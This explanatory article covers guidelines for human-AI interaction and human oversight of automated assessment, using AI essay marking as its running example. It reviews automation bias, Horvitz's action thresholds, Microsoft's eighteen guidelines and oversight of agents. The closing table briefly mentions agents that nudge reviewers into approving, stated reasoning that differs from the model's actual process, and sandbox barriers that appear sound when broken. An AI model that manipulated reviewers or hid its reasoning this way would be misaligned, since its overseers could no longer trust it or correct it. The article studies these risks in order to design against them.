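# Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction and the Human Oversight of Automated Judgement

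## What do interaction guidelines and human oversight cover?

Guidelines for human-AI interaction are recommendations for designers of AI systems on what to tell users about a system's abilities, how to present its results, and how to let users correct it when it goes wrong. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Both apply to automated assessment, where a computer system produces a judgement about a person or a case, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a risk score, and an organisation asks somebody to check it.

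Suppose an AI marking system gives an essay 5 out of 10, and a teacher must confirm or change the mark. The teacher is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's judgement on a case and can accept or reject it. Changing the mark is called an override. If a panel of experienced markers would have agreed on a 7, the 5 is wrong, and the case for having a teacher review it depends on the teacher noticing the error.

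New Zealand has marked school writing tests in a similar way since 2025. Its qualifications authority, NZQA, wanted to return results faster. The software and some other changes brought them forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks compared with 2024, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. For the May 2025 round, NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who marked 20,128 responses without seeing the machine's score. They took the scripts near the pass boundary and every script the software flagged as low-confidence, for instance because the answer was very short or repetitive. NZQA's chief executive said in 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) that the human mark would prevail where the two differed. Most other scripts kept the machine's mark.

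In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared machine and human totals, each out of 16, on 32,406 responses from the first round of 2026. The totals were identical for 40.1% of responses and within one point for 84.5%. NZQA had picked mostly difficult scripts for human marking, so agreement on ordinary ones may well be higher, and human markers also differ among themselves. When a machine total differs from what a careful person would have given, the difference is usually small, which makes it harder to spot than a large error.

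### Who decides, and what happens by default

The same 5 can reach the student by several routes.

| Arrangement | What happens to the 5 | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | It becomes the mark at once | The 5 stands |
| AI-as-advisor | The teacher reads it as a suggestion and decides on a mark | The essay has no mark |
| Human in the loop | It waits for the teacher's approval | The essay has no mark |
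| Monitoring with power to step in | It goes out unless the teacher stops it | The 5 stands |
| Review on appeal | It has gone out already; a teacher rereads the essay if the student objects | The 5 stands |

The right-hand column separates these arrangements better than the usual distinction between people "in" and "on" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts them at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. Baum and Laux see this step as a change in the kind of role the person has. It also changes what happens when the person stops working. If the teacher has to approve results, they are late, but if the teacher can only veto them, every error goes through,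 possibly without anyone noticing.

AI-as-advisor is also a gate, because the essay gets no mark without the teacher. But the teacher must still decide on a mark, and the AI's suggested 5 is one consideration. If the AI's 5 is instead awaiting approval, it is practically the mark already, and the teacher can agree with one click.

The timing of a review also limits what it can correct. A head of department who reads the system's logs every Friday can have the software adjusted, but can't correct Tuesday's marks before students see them unless the school holds all marks until Friday. Some writers use the term "over the loop" for this more distant role, in which people set objectives and review overall performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control but becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises, while oversight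 from over the loop can handle the volume but detects harm to individuals late.

If a person reviews a mark only on appeal, the student has to suspect the error first. English students can already challenge a result and ask for a second human review. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported a warning from the head of the exams regulator that this would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker. A second human review is hard to offer when no person did the first. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* restates the rule that English exam boards cannot use AI as the only means of determining a student's mark.

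Writers disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term for the work of someone outside the process who has the preparation and power to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Under either definition, a teacher who approves every mark without reading it has a formal role but provides no oversight.

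### How a review can go wrong

With the 5 on the screen, the teacher can respond correctly by confirming the score if it is right or changing it to the right one if it is wrong. Confirming a wrong 5 is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call these two failures detrimental adherence and detrimental overriding.

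Two rates describe a reviewer's record. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI judgements that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct AI judgements that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose the system marks 100 essays and gets 20 wrong. A teacher who corrects 8 of those 20, and changes 4 of the 80 correct marks to wrong ones, has a catch rate of 40% and a wrong-override rate of 5%. Changing a 5 to a 3 when the essay deserved a 7 is an override but not a catch, because the mark is still wrong.

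*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can check case by case. A teacher may distrust the software and still approve every mark because there are ninety essays to get through. Frequent agreement is not a good sign in itself, either. If the system is right nine times in ten, a teacher who confirms every mark will look accurate but catch none of its errors. Researchers hope for appropriate reliance, which means that people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

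Experimenters often study this with a set-up borrowed from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of the usual measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer. If a teacher would have given a mark of 8 but settles on 6 after seeing the AI's 5, the teacher has moved two of the three points, a weight of two thirds. Neither measure shows whether people were right to move, because that depends on the correct answer.

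Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a teacher can also accept a wrong 5 after misreading the essay. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error means following wrong advice, as when the teacher confirms the 5 even though the essay in front of them deserves a 7. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software flags doubtful scripts but not this one, so the teacher never notices that the student answered a different question.

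In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flying task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, over eight short flights with a hundred events in all. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while those without it missed 0.18. On another six, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the experimenters had told them the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

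The same aid raised the average number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67 out of 100, so it helped people overall even though it hurt them where it failed. The participants were undergraduates, and teachers have no infallible gauge to consult, so those error rates can't be assumed to hold for marking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, also reports both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect.

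### From control rooms to chatbots

In early automation, the loop was a real circuit. Sensors sent readings to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machinery, and engineers extended the circuit so that a person could supervise it (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*). As the controller did more, the person was increasingly left to watch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how this changes the person's job in process plants and on flight decks.

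She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that were too hard to automate. The designer doesn't choose these tasks to suit human abilities. They mostly consist of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Later literature calls this deskilling. Yet operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They also have to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do this. Monitoring is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited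 experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge argued that if a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for finding fault with those decisions. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training one.

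Only part of this applies to the teacher. A teacher can check an essay without time pressure, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Careful human judgement is also the standard for marking, so checking a 5 is not impossible in Bainbridge's sense, though checking a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors might be. The loss of practice does apply to teachers. Today's teachers learned to mark by marking, just as the former manual operators of 1983 had learned their plants by running them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the day relied on skills that later generations would not have.

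Much of the next evidence came from aviation, because the industry had automated cockpits heavily to reduce human error. Skitka and her colleagues worked in that setting for NASA. About thirty years after the original paper, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30* compared its warnings with newer technology and concluded that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

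Machine learning gave "human in the loop" more meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a user must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential action, and to machine learning, where people's labels and feedback help to train a model. Wilson and colleagues object that an AI system contains anything like a loop only when people are helping to train it. A deployed marking system can give a mark of 5 without receiving anything back. They call it "humanwashing" to advertise a human in the loop without saying what the human achieves.

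With generative AI, the reviewer is often just the user. Chatbot providers warn that their systems make mistakes and recommend checking important answers. Some checking is more organised. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers.

### Why the two subjects belong together

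Oversight rules and interfaces tend to come from different people. A legislator or head teacher decides that somebody must check the marks, and a software team decides what that person sees. Design guidance, such as the eighteen guidelines that Microsoft researchers published in 2019, is written for the software team, but the oversight rule depends on it too. To step in, a reviewer needs what Gaube and colleagues call "the understanding to recognize when action is needed", and the control to act. Both depend heavily on the interface. A teacher who gets a number and an Approve button is less likely to notice that two points are missing than one who gets the essay, the marking criteria and a note of where the software was unsure.

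However, showing people more detail about an AI's advice can make the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, even though the experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the sources agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

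Oversight policies mostly assume that reviewers will find the errors. The researcher Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, called this "an uninterrogated assumption" in 2022 and warned that such policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. Examining the assumption raises three questions. What does good design require of a system whose output people must check? Why should a person review the judgement at all, especially when the machine may be more accurate? And do reviewers correct more wrong marks than they spoil good ones?

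## What do the established guidelines ask of an AI system?

Much of the current guidance on human-AI interaction goes back to a disagreement in the 1990s. Some researchers wanted software agents that would watch people work and take over some of their tasks. Others thought designers should improve menus, buttons and displays so that people could do the work themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for doing both and set out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the machine can take the next step. Mutlu still teaches the paper to interaction design students as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

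Horvitz tried out his ideas at Microsoft in LookOut, an add-on to the company's email program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Several of the principles aim to limit the damage from a wrong guess. People should be able to start and stop the service easily and to refine what it produces. When the software is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a suitable week and left the rest to the user.

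### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz also argued that software should act on its own only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and the software either creates it or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, u, which is a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utilities are:

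Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Let B be the benefit of acting rather than waiting when the user wants the appointment, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't want it, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the threshold that Horvitz calls p*:

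p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose a wrong action does 9 units of harm and a right one brings 1 unit of benefit. The threshold is 9 / (1 + 9), so the software should act only when it is more than 90% confident. At 95% confidence, acting brings an average benefit of 0.95 and an average harm of 0.45, which leaves the user better off by 0.5. At 85%, the benefit is 0.85 and the harm is 1.35, so the user would be better off if the software did nothing, even though it would usually be right. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If they are equal, it falls to 50%.

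The threshold also depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises C and the threshold with it. The threshold falls on a large screen, where the window is less of a nuisance, and when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by having to open the calendar themselves. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

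The software has a third option, which is to ask the user. Suppose a question reduces the user's utility by 0.2 through lost attention, whatever the answer. Asking then gains 0.8 if they want the appointment and loses 0.2 if they don't, so its expected utility is p − 0.2. With the same 9 and 1 as before, the software should wait below 20% confidence, ask between 20% and about 98%, and act only above that. The threshold for acting rises from 90% because the software can now ask instead, with little loss to the user.

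A school could use the same formula to decide which marks to release without review. Here p is the probability that the mark is right, acting means releasing it, and waiting means leaving the essay for the teacher to mark. The benefit of acting is mostly the teacher's time saved, and the harm is mostly to a student who gets the wrong mark. NZQA's practice of sending scripts near the pass boundary to human markers fits this reasoning. A one-point error there can turn a pass into a fail, so a wrong mark does more harm and the software should have to be more confident.

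The formula only works if the confidence figure is accurate. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence in a batch of marks, but only 80% of them are right. If releasing a correct mark gains 1 point and releasing a wrong one loses 9, the school would expect to gain half a point per mark on average but would actually lose one.

Other parts of the LookOut example apply less well to marking. LookOut's users know whether they want a meeting, so they can answer its question correctly with almost no effort. A teacher who sees "Is this a 5?" has to read the essay to find out, and may still get it wrong. LookOut's users also experience both the benefits and the harms of its actions. In marking, the school saves time but the student is harmed by any error, so somebody has to decide on the student's behalf whether to count the harm of a wrong mark as 9 or 90.

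### Eighteen guidelines from 168 recommendations

Twenty years later, Horvitz was one of thirteen contributors to a more general list, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). It brought together advice that was scattered across research papers, company documents and magazine articles. The team collected 168 candidate recommendations, and three members sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI ("display output effectively"). That left 20 draft guidelines.

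Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of the draft guidelines in AI products, covering 13 products or features in all. They merged guidelines that overlapped, split one that combined three instructions, and removed some they could rarely see in use. This left 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles that Horvitz proposed in 1999.

| Stage | Guideline | What the designer should do |
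|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Describe its abilities |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell users how often to expect mistakes |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Choose a moment that suits the user's task |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Display what the present task needs |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Fit users' culture and expectations |
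| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Make the service easy to call up |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Make it easy to close or ignore |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | Make wrong results easy to edit or undo |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Have the system ask or do less if it is unsure what the user wants |
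| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offer an explanation |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Let users refer back to them |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Personalise the service from past actions |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Limit disruptive changes |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Invite reactions to particular results |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how an action affects later results |
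| | 17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the system monitors and does |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or altered abilities |

Amershi and colleagues wanted guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at an interface, so they left out Horvitz's principle of weighing expected costs and benefits, which developers have to apply when they build the model. As a result, none of the 18 guidelines sets how confident a system must be before it acts. A marking program could explain its marks clearly and make them very easy to edit, yet still release marks that it should have held back.

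### The guidelines on a marking screen

A teacher needs to know what the software can mark before relying on a suggested mark of 5. Under guideline 1, the screen might show that the software handles persuasive essays of 200 to 600 words and scores structure, vocabulary and spelling, but doesn't check facts. The teacher would then know to look out for invented statistics.

Guideline 2 is about how often the software is wrong. In the study that tested the list, one evaluator cited as good practice a music service that introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That wording may be enough for suggesting songs, but a teacher using software to mark essays needs figures. Microsoft's *Pattern 2C* (2021), part of a toolkit built around the guidelines, recommends giving performance in units that users understand, with separate figures for conditions or groups where the system may do worse.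 For instance, the screen could show that the software comes within one mark of experienced markers on 85 essays in 100, but on only 65 in 100 when the essays are very short.

Even good figures of this kind don't show the teacher which marks are wrong. A teacher who knows to expect about ten errors in a pile of 90 essays would still have to read all 90 to find them. Microsoft warns designers not to replace alerts with general performance information in cases where the system does badly. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021) lists such alerts among its patterns, along with matching the precision of a number to the system's performance. If the software is usually accurate only to within a mark, "4 to 6" reflects its accuracy better than "5", and much better than "5.2".

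Under guideline 9, a teacher who notices an error should be able to correct it easily. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* lists patterns such as switching a classification, making detailed edits and undoing an automated action. A teacher should be able to change the 5 to a 7 in one step, alter the score for a single criterion, and take back an approval given by mistake. One evaluator in the study complained about an activity tracker that let people delete a step count but not edit it. A marking screen would have a similar problem if the teacher could reject the 5 but had to start a new form to enter a 7.

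The effort of changing a mark matters because the teacher compares it with the effort of approving. If approval takes one click and a change requires a written justification, a tired teacher with a slight doubt will probably approve. A school that wants to see why marks changed could make the two choices more equal by asking for a short reason either way. But making correction easier doesn't help a teacher who hasn't noticed the error, and it also makes it easier to change a correct 5 to a wrong 7.

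Guideline 10 is the closest in the list to a rule for sending cases to a person. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of a phone assistant that can't determine whom to call, where asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" is less trouble than ringing the wrong person. Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), in an article also called *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, mention that the system can instead withdraw and let the user finish the task. Marking software with low confidence in its mark for an essay could show two possible marks, score only the criteria on which its confidence was high, or pass the essay to the teacher unmarked.

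The draft list included "fallback to a human where appropriate" and "informing the user when to take control" as separate guidelines. The team found few examples of either in products, decided that both were instances of guideline 10, and merged them into it. This made sense for the products they examined, such as email filters and shopping recommendations, where the user is already present and there is usually nobody else to fall back on. In automated assessment, the handover to a person is the main safeguard, but the final list has no separate guideline for it.

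Guideline 10 is also worded too narrowly for a marking system. It applies when the system is uncertain "about a user's goals", but the teacher's goal is clearly to give the essay the right mark, and the software may be unsure about the essay itself. Microsoft's later *Fall back to other strategies* covers this better. Designers choose a confidence threshold beyond which failure becomes more likely or more serious, and the system hands over to another method or to a person when it reaches that threshold. This is close to Horvitz's p*, although the page has no formula for setting the threshold.

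Microsoft also lists ways in which a handover can fail. The signal may be unclear or come too late, or the person may not know how to take over or what to do next. A red flag beside an essay has some of these problems. The teacher can't tell whether the software had trouble reading the handwriting, classified the answer as off topic or rated two marks as about equally likely, and each of these needs a different check. Even a good flag depends on the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong 5, the essay arrives without a flag, which makes an omission error more likely.

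An explanation, the subject of guideline 11, might help with a confident error if it gives the teacher something to check. If the explanation is "5, because the third paragraph makes a claim without evidence", the teacher can reread that paragraph and may find the evidence there. "5, because the argument is underdeveloped" only restates the judgement in words. Designers call both of these local explanations because they explain a single result. A global explanation describes how the whole system works, for example by listing the criteria and how much each one counts.

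Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did* (2021) advises designers to apply this guideline judiciously, because the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust and lead to over-reliance. Amershi and colleagues also point out that if search engines explained their rankings, web page owners could use the explanations to manipulate the rankings. Students could do the same with a detailed account of how the software awards marks.

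A teacher who uses the software for a year learns where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Under Microsoft's *Guideline 14*, developers should avoid introducing new errors on tasks that the system used to do well. Suppose the old version marks 90 essays in 100 correctly and the teacher catches all 10 errors. The new version fixes eight of those errors but gets five of the other 90 essays wrong, so it is more accurate overall, with 93 correct. However, the teacher had good reason to trust the old version on those five essays. If the teacher still doesn't check them, five wrong marks reach students after the update, where none did before.

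For this reason, a notice that says only "improved accuracy" isn't much use to a reviewer. Microsoft's *Guideline 18* recommends telling users about major updates so that they can adjust their expectations, and notes that performance can get worse in some areas while improving overall. The teacher needs a notice that names the kinds of essay on which the new version does worse. A school could also refuse updates in the middle of a marking round, so that equally good essays don't get different marks from different versions.

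Other guidelines on the list can cause problems when the user is a reviewer. Guideline 13 recommends that the system learn from what users do. If marking software learned from the teacher's decisions, it might treat every approval as confirmation that the mark was right, even for essays the teacher never read.

None of the 18 guidelines directly recommends making an answer easy to check, either. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a later guide, names three goals for designers: helping users form a realistic picture of the system, signalling when they should verify an answer, and reducing the mental effort of verifying it. It cites guidelines 1, 2 and 11 in connection with the first goal. It also says that achieving the goals may require new kinds of interface, and that many measures against over-reliance can backfire. The teacher might find checking easier if each criterion's score appeared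 next to the passage it refers to, which an accuracy figure and an edit button don't provide.

### What the practitioner study tested

Amershi and colleagues tested whether the guidelines applied to real products. They recruited 49 people who worked in or studied interaction design, mostly through mailing lists at a large software company, and chose 20 popular products in ten categories, including web search, navigation, email, voice assistants and activity trackers. Each participant examined one feature of a product they already knew. For each guideline, participants looked for places where the product followed or broke it and rated how clearly it did so, or answered that the guideline did not apply.

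After the team removed duplicates and corrected misunderstandings, 785 examples remained. Participants rated 313 as applications of a guideline, 277 as violations and 89 as neutral, and judged that the guideline did not apply in the other 106. Excluding those 106, 46% of the examples were applications and 41% were violations. Participants were deliberately searching for both kinds of example, so these percentages aren't compliance rates for the industry.

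Guidelines 2 (error rates), 11 (explanations) and 17 (global settings) stood out as relevant but often violated. The first two are among those a reviewer would most need. Some products gave no explanation, and others gave an unhelpful one. For example, a navigation app labelled its suggestion the "best route" with no indication of what made it best. Guideline 11 also had one of the lowest counts of "does not apply", which suggests that participants could easily imagine wanting an explanation and often couldn't find one.

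Some guidelines were difficult to judge from the screen. Participants found no examples of guideline 10 in the two social networks and none of guideline 14 in the two activity trackers. Several said they would need more than one session with the product, or some knowledge of its algorithm. A school choosing marking software would have the same difficulty. An hour's demonstration would show whether a mark was easy to change, but not whether the software held back when it should or whether the next update would introduce new errors.

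Participants also disagreed about bias. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another pointed out that such an app offered no way to set a walking speed and so assumed its users were healthy. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a diverse group of evaluators may be necessary to spot such problems. In marking, a bias against students writing in a second language would be even harder to see, because each mark could look reasonable on its own and the pattern would show only across many essays.

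The study also tested the guidelines' wording. Participants confused some guidelines with others, including guideline 1, on what a system can do, and guideline 2, on how well it can do it. The team therefore rewrote nine guidelines. Eleven more experts preferred the new version of each except guideline 15, on feedback, but five of them still found guidelines 1 and 2 somewhat hard to tell apart.

There is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many consumer products and that designers can mostly understand them, but the study didn't measure whether following them leads to better decisions. A participant could count a product's reason for its recommendation as an application of guideline 11, whether or not the reason would have helped anyone notice a mistake. The participants were also evaluating features like music suggestions and album recommendations, where the user can usually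 tell at once whether the result is good. Amershi and colleagues suggested that high-risk or heavily regulated areas might need specialised guidelines, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* explains that the list was never meant as a simple checklist.

To test a guideline for reviewers, researchers would need to know the correct mark for each essay in advance. They could then give some teachers a screen that follows the guideline and others a screen that doesn't, and compare how often each group catches wrong marks and how often it overrides correct ones.

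## Have the guidelines been tested, and how do they extend to generative AI and agents?

Four years after the 18 guidelines came out, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) tested how each one affects people's opinion of a product. Two of the researchers had also helped write the guidelines.

The researchers ran a separate online survey for each guideline. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. For guideline 9, on correction, both products suggested slide layouts, but only one let users adjust a layout after choosing it. The researchers also varied how well the products were said to work, telling some participants that both worked well "most of the time" and others that they only "sometimes" did.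 Participants rated each product for trust, quality and how it would make them feel, and then chose the one they would rather use.

Sixteen of the surveys worked, and in their 1,043 valid responses, 904 people (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61% for showing contextually relevant information to 98% for offering an explanation. Each survey described a different feature, so the figures can't be used to rank the guidelines by importance.

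The survey on guideline 2, about telling users how often the system makes mistakes, was one of the two that failed. One product description introduced the slide designs with "you might like" and the other with "you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't connect it with how well the product worked. An evaluator in the 2019 study had praised very similar wording in a music service. A teacher reading "this essay might be a 5" could also easily miss the warning that the score may be wrong.

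The survey on explanations supports Microsoft's warning that merely offering an explanation can increase trust. People trusted the product more when its description mentioned that an explanation was available, even though the description didn't give the explanation's content. The increase was very slightly larger when the software performed badly.

The study measured participants' preferences and did not ask them to find errors. Suppose the marking software gets 20 essays in 100 wrong, and teachers using a plain screen catch 8 of those errors. If a new screen with explanations makes teachers more trusting, and they catch only 6, they could still prefer it in a survey like this one. Li and colleagues chose office software because they thought experts should evaluate high-stakes products. They recommended their method for early planning, before there is anything for people to use.

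Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 1,016 of the participants' responses by how people approach technology, including their attitude to risk, their confidence with computers and whether they learn by tinkering. They found 112 patterns that the overall figures did not show. A screen that suits most teachers may therefore suit cautious ones badly, and a school won't discover this if it tests the screen only on enthusiasts.

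### What Google, Apple and IBM add

Google and Apple have also published guidelines. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared them with Microsoft's and found that Microsoft's set was the shortest and the only one that came with an account of how it was developed and evaluated. Google and Apple wrote mainly for developers, whereas Microsoft concentrated on the user's experience.

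The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's PAIR research team, combines design patterns, case studies and longer chapters. Google revised it in 2021 and again by 2024, when it presented the guidebook in *People-centered AI*, a session on generative products. The seven questions in Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* overlap heavily with the 18 guidelines, since they cover introducing users to a feature, explaining it, balancing control with automation and helping when something goes wrong. Designers have to answer two of the seven before there is a screen to evaluate: whether to use AI at all, and how to build the dataset responsibly.

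Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five newer principles from the guidebook. One is to choose a level of autonomy that fits the task, the user's expertise and the effort of steering the system. Another is to evaluate the model on the ways people use it, because these can differ from standard benchmarks. For marking software, that would mean testing it on the school's own essays, including crossed-out and unfinished ones.

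Apple's design guidelines start with the role machine learning plays in an app, then offer patterns for collecting data from users and displaying results. By 2025, the guidelines had separate pages for machine learning and generative AI.

IBM's design principles are for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier guidance was mostly meant for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. They propose six principles, each with four strategies. Three reinterpret familiar advice: design responsibly, help users form an accurate mental model, and design for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three cover features they consider distinctive of generative AI.

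One of these features is variability, which means the same request can produce a different answer each time. The designer should prepare users for this and help them compare the results. Suppose a teacher has a model mark one essay five times and gets 5, 5, 6, 7 and 5. The spread suggests the mark is doubtful, which the teacher couldn't have seen from a single 5. But five identical marks wouldn't prove the mark was right, because the model could be making the same mistake each time.

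Designing for co-creation means giving users ways to shape the output, such as help with writing a request and the ability to edit the result. A teacher could rewrite two sentences of the model's feedback and keep the rest. This is convenient, but afterwards it is hard to tell whether the teacher checked the unchanged sentences.

The remaining principle is to design for imperfection. Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in the output, such as invented facts, from output that doesn't match what the user wanted. Better models may get rid of the flaws, but a teacher who asks for "brief feedback" might still get three words when they wanted three sentences.

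Weisz and colleagues also think some older advice fits generative AI badly. Designers can't easily make clear what a system can do if its developers keep discovering new abilities. An explanation may matter less to somebody who just wants a good picture. They also argue that false positives and false negatives, which Google's guidance tells designers to weigh, are meaningless for generated content. That is reasonable for a picture or a paragraph of feedback, but a generative model that marks essays still gives a score, and the score can be too high or too low. The teacher still needs to know the reason for it.

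IBM's team tested the principles much as Microsoft had. Eighteen design practitioners looked for examples of the principles in nine commercial products and judged whether they were clear and relevant. Two product teams then used the principles in their own work. Like Microsoft, IBM did not measure whether users caught more errors.

### Why long text and many steps are harder to check

A teacher can check a single mark from grading software against the essay. If the software also writes a page of feedback, the teacher has perhaps fifteen statements to check, and a wrong one is easy to miss when the feedback is well written.

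Agents add another difficulty. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as opening files and sending emails, with little supervision. A marking agent might download 90 essays, match them to the class list, mark them, write feedback, enter the results and email the parents. If it swaps two students' files when matching them, both essays get the right marks, but each mark goes to the wrong student. A teacher who rereads either essay beside its mark will find nothing wrong.

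Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of completing 20 steps without a mistake, so about one run in three contains at least one error.

Programmers already face this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that produced no warning. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

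Passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee acceptable work either. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, cite evidence that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that pass a benchmark. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, points out that most research on oversight still concerns conventional AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents weaken the oversight they depend on.

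### Plans, approvals and activity logs

Newer guidance is meant to let people step in before the work is finished. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six interface patterns that regulators could require. Each pattern has weaknesses, as the marking agent shows.

| Pattern | What the teacher would get | How it can fail |
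|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A list of what the agent intends to do and has done | The stated reasoning may not match the model's actual process |
| Interruption and takeover | A way to pause the agent and mark an essay by hand | Stopping midway may leave a job half done |
| Watch mode | An agent that works on student records only under supervision | The teacher may watch without paying attention |
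| User-set rules | "Ask me before failing anyone" | The agent may misread a vague rule or nudge the teacher to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to delete a wrong note about a student | The setting may be hard to find |
| Sandbox status | A sign that the agent is confined to a copy of the markbook, and that the barrier is holding | A poor measure may make a broken barrier look sound |

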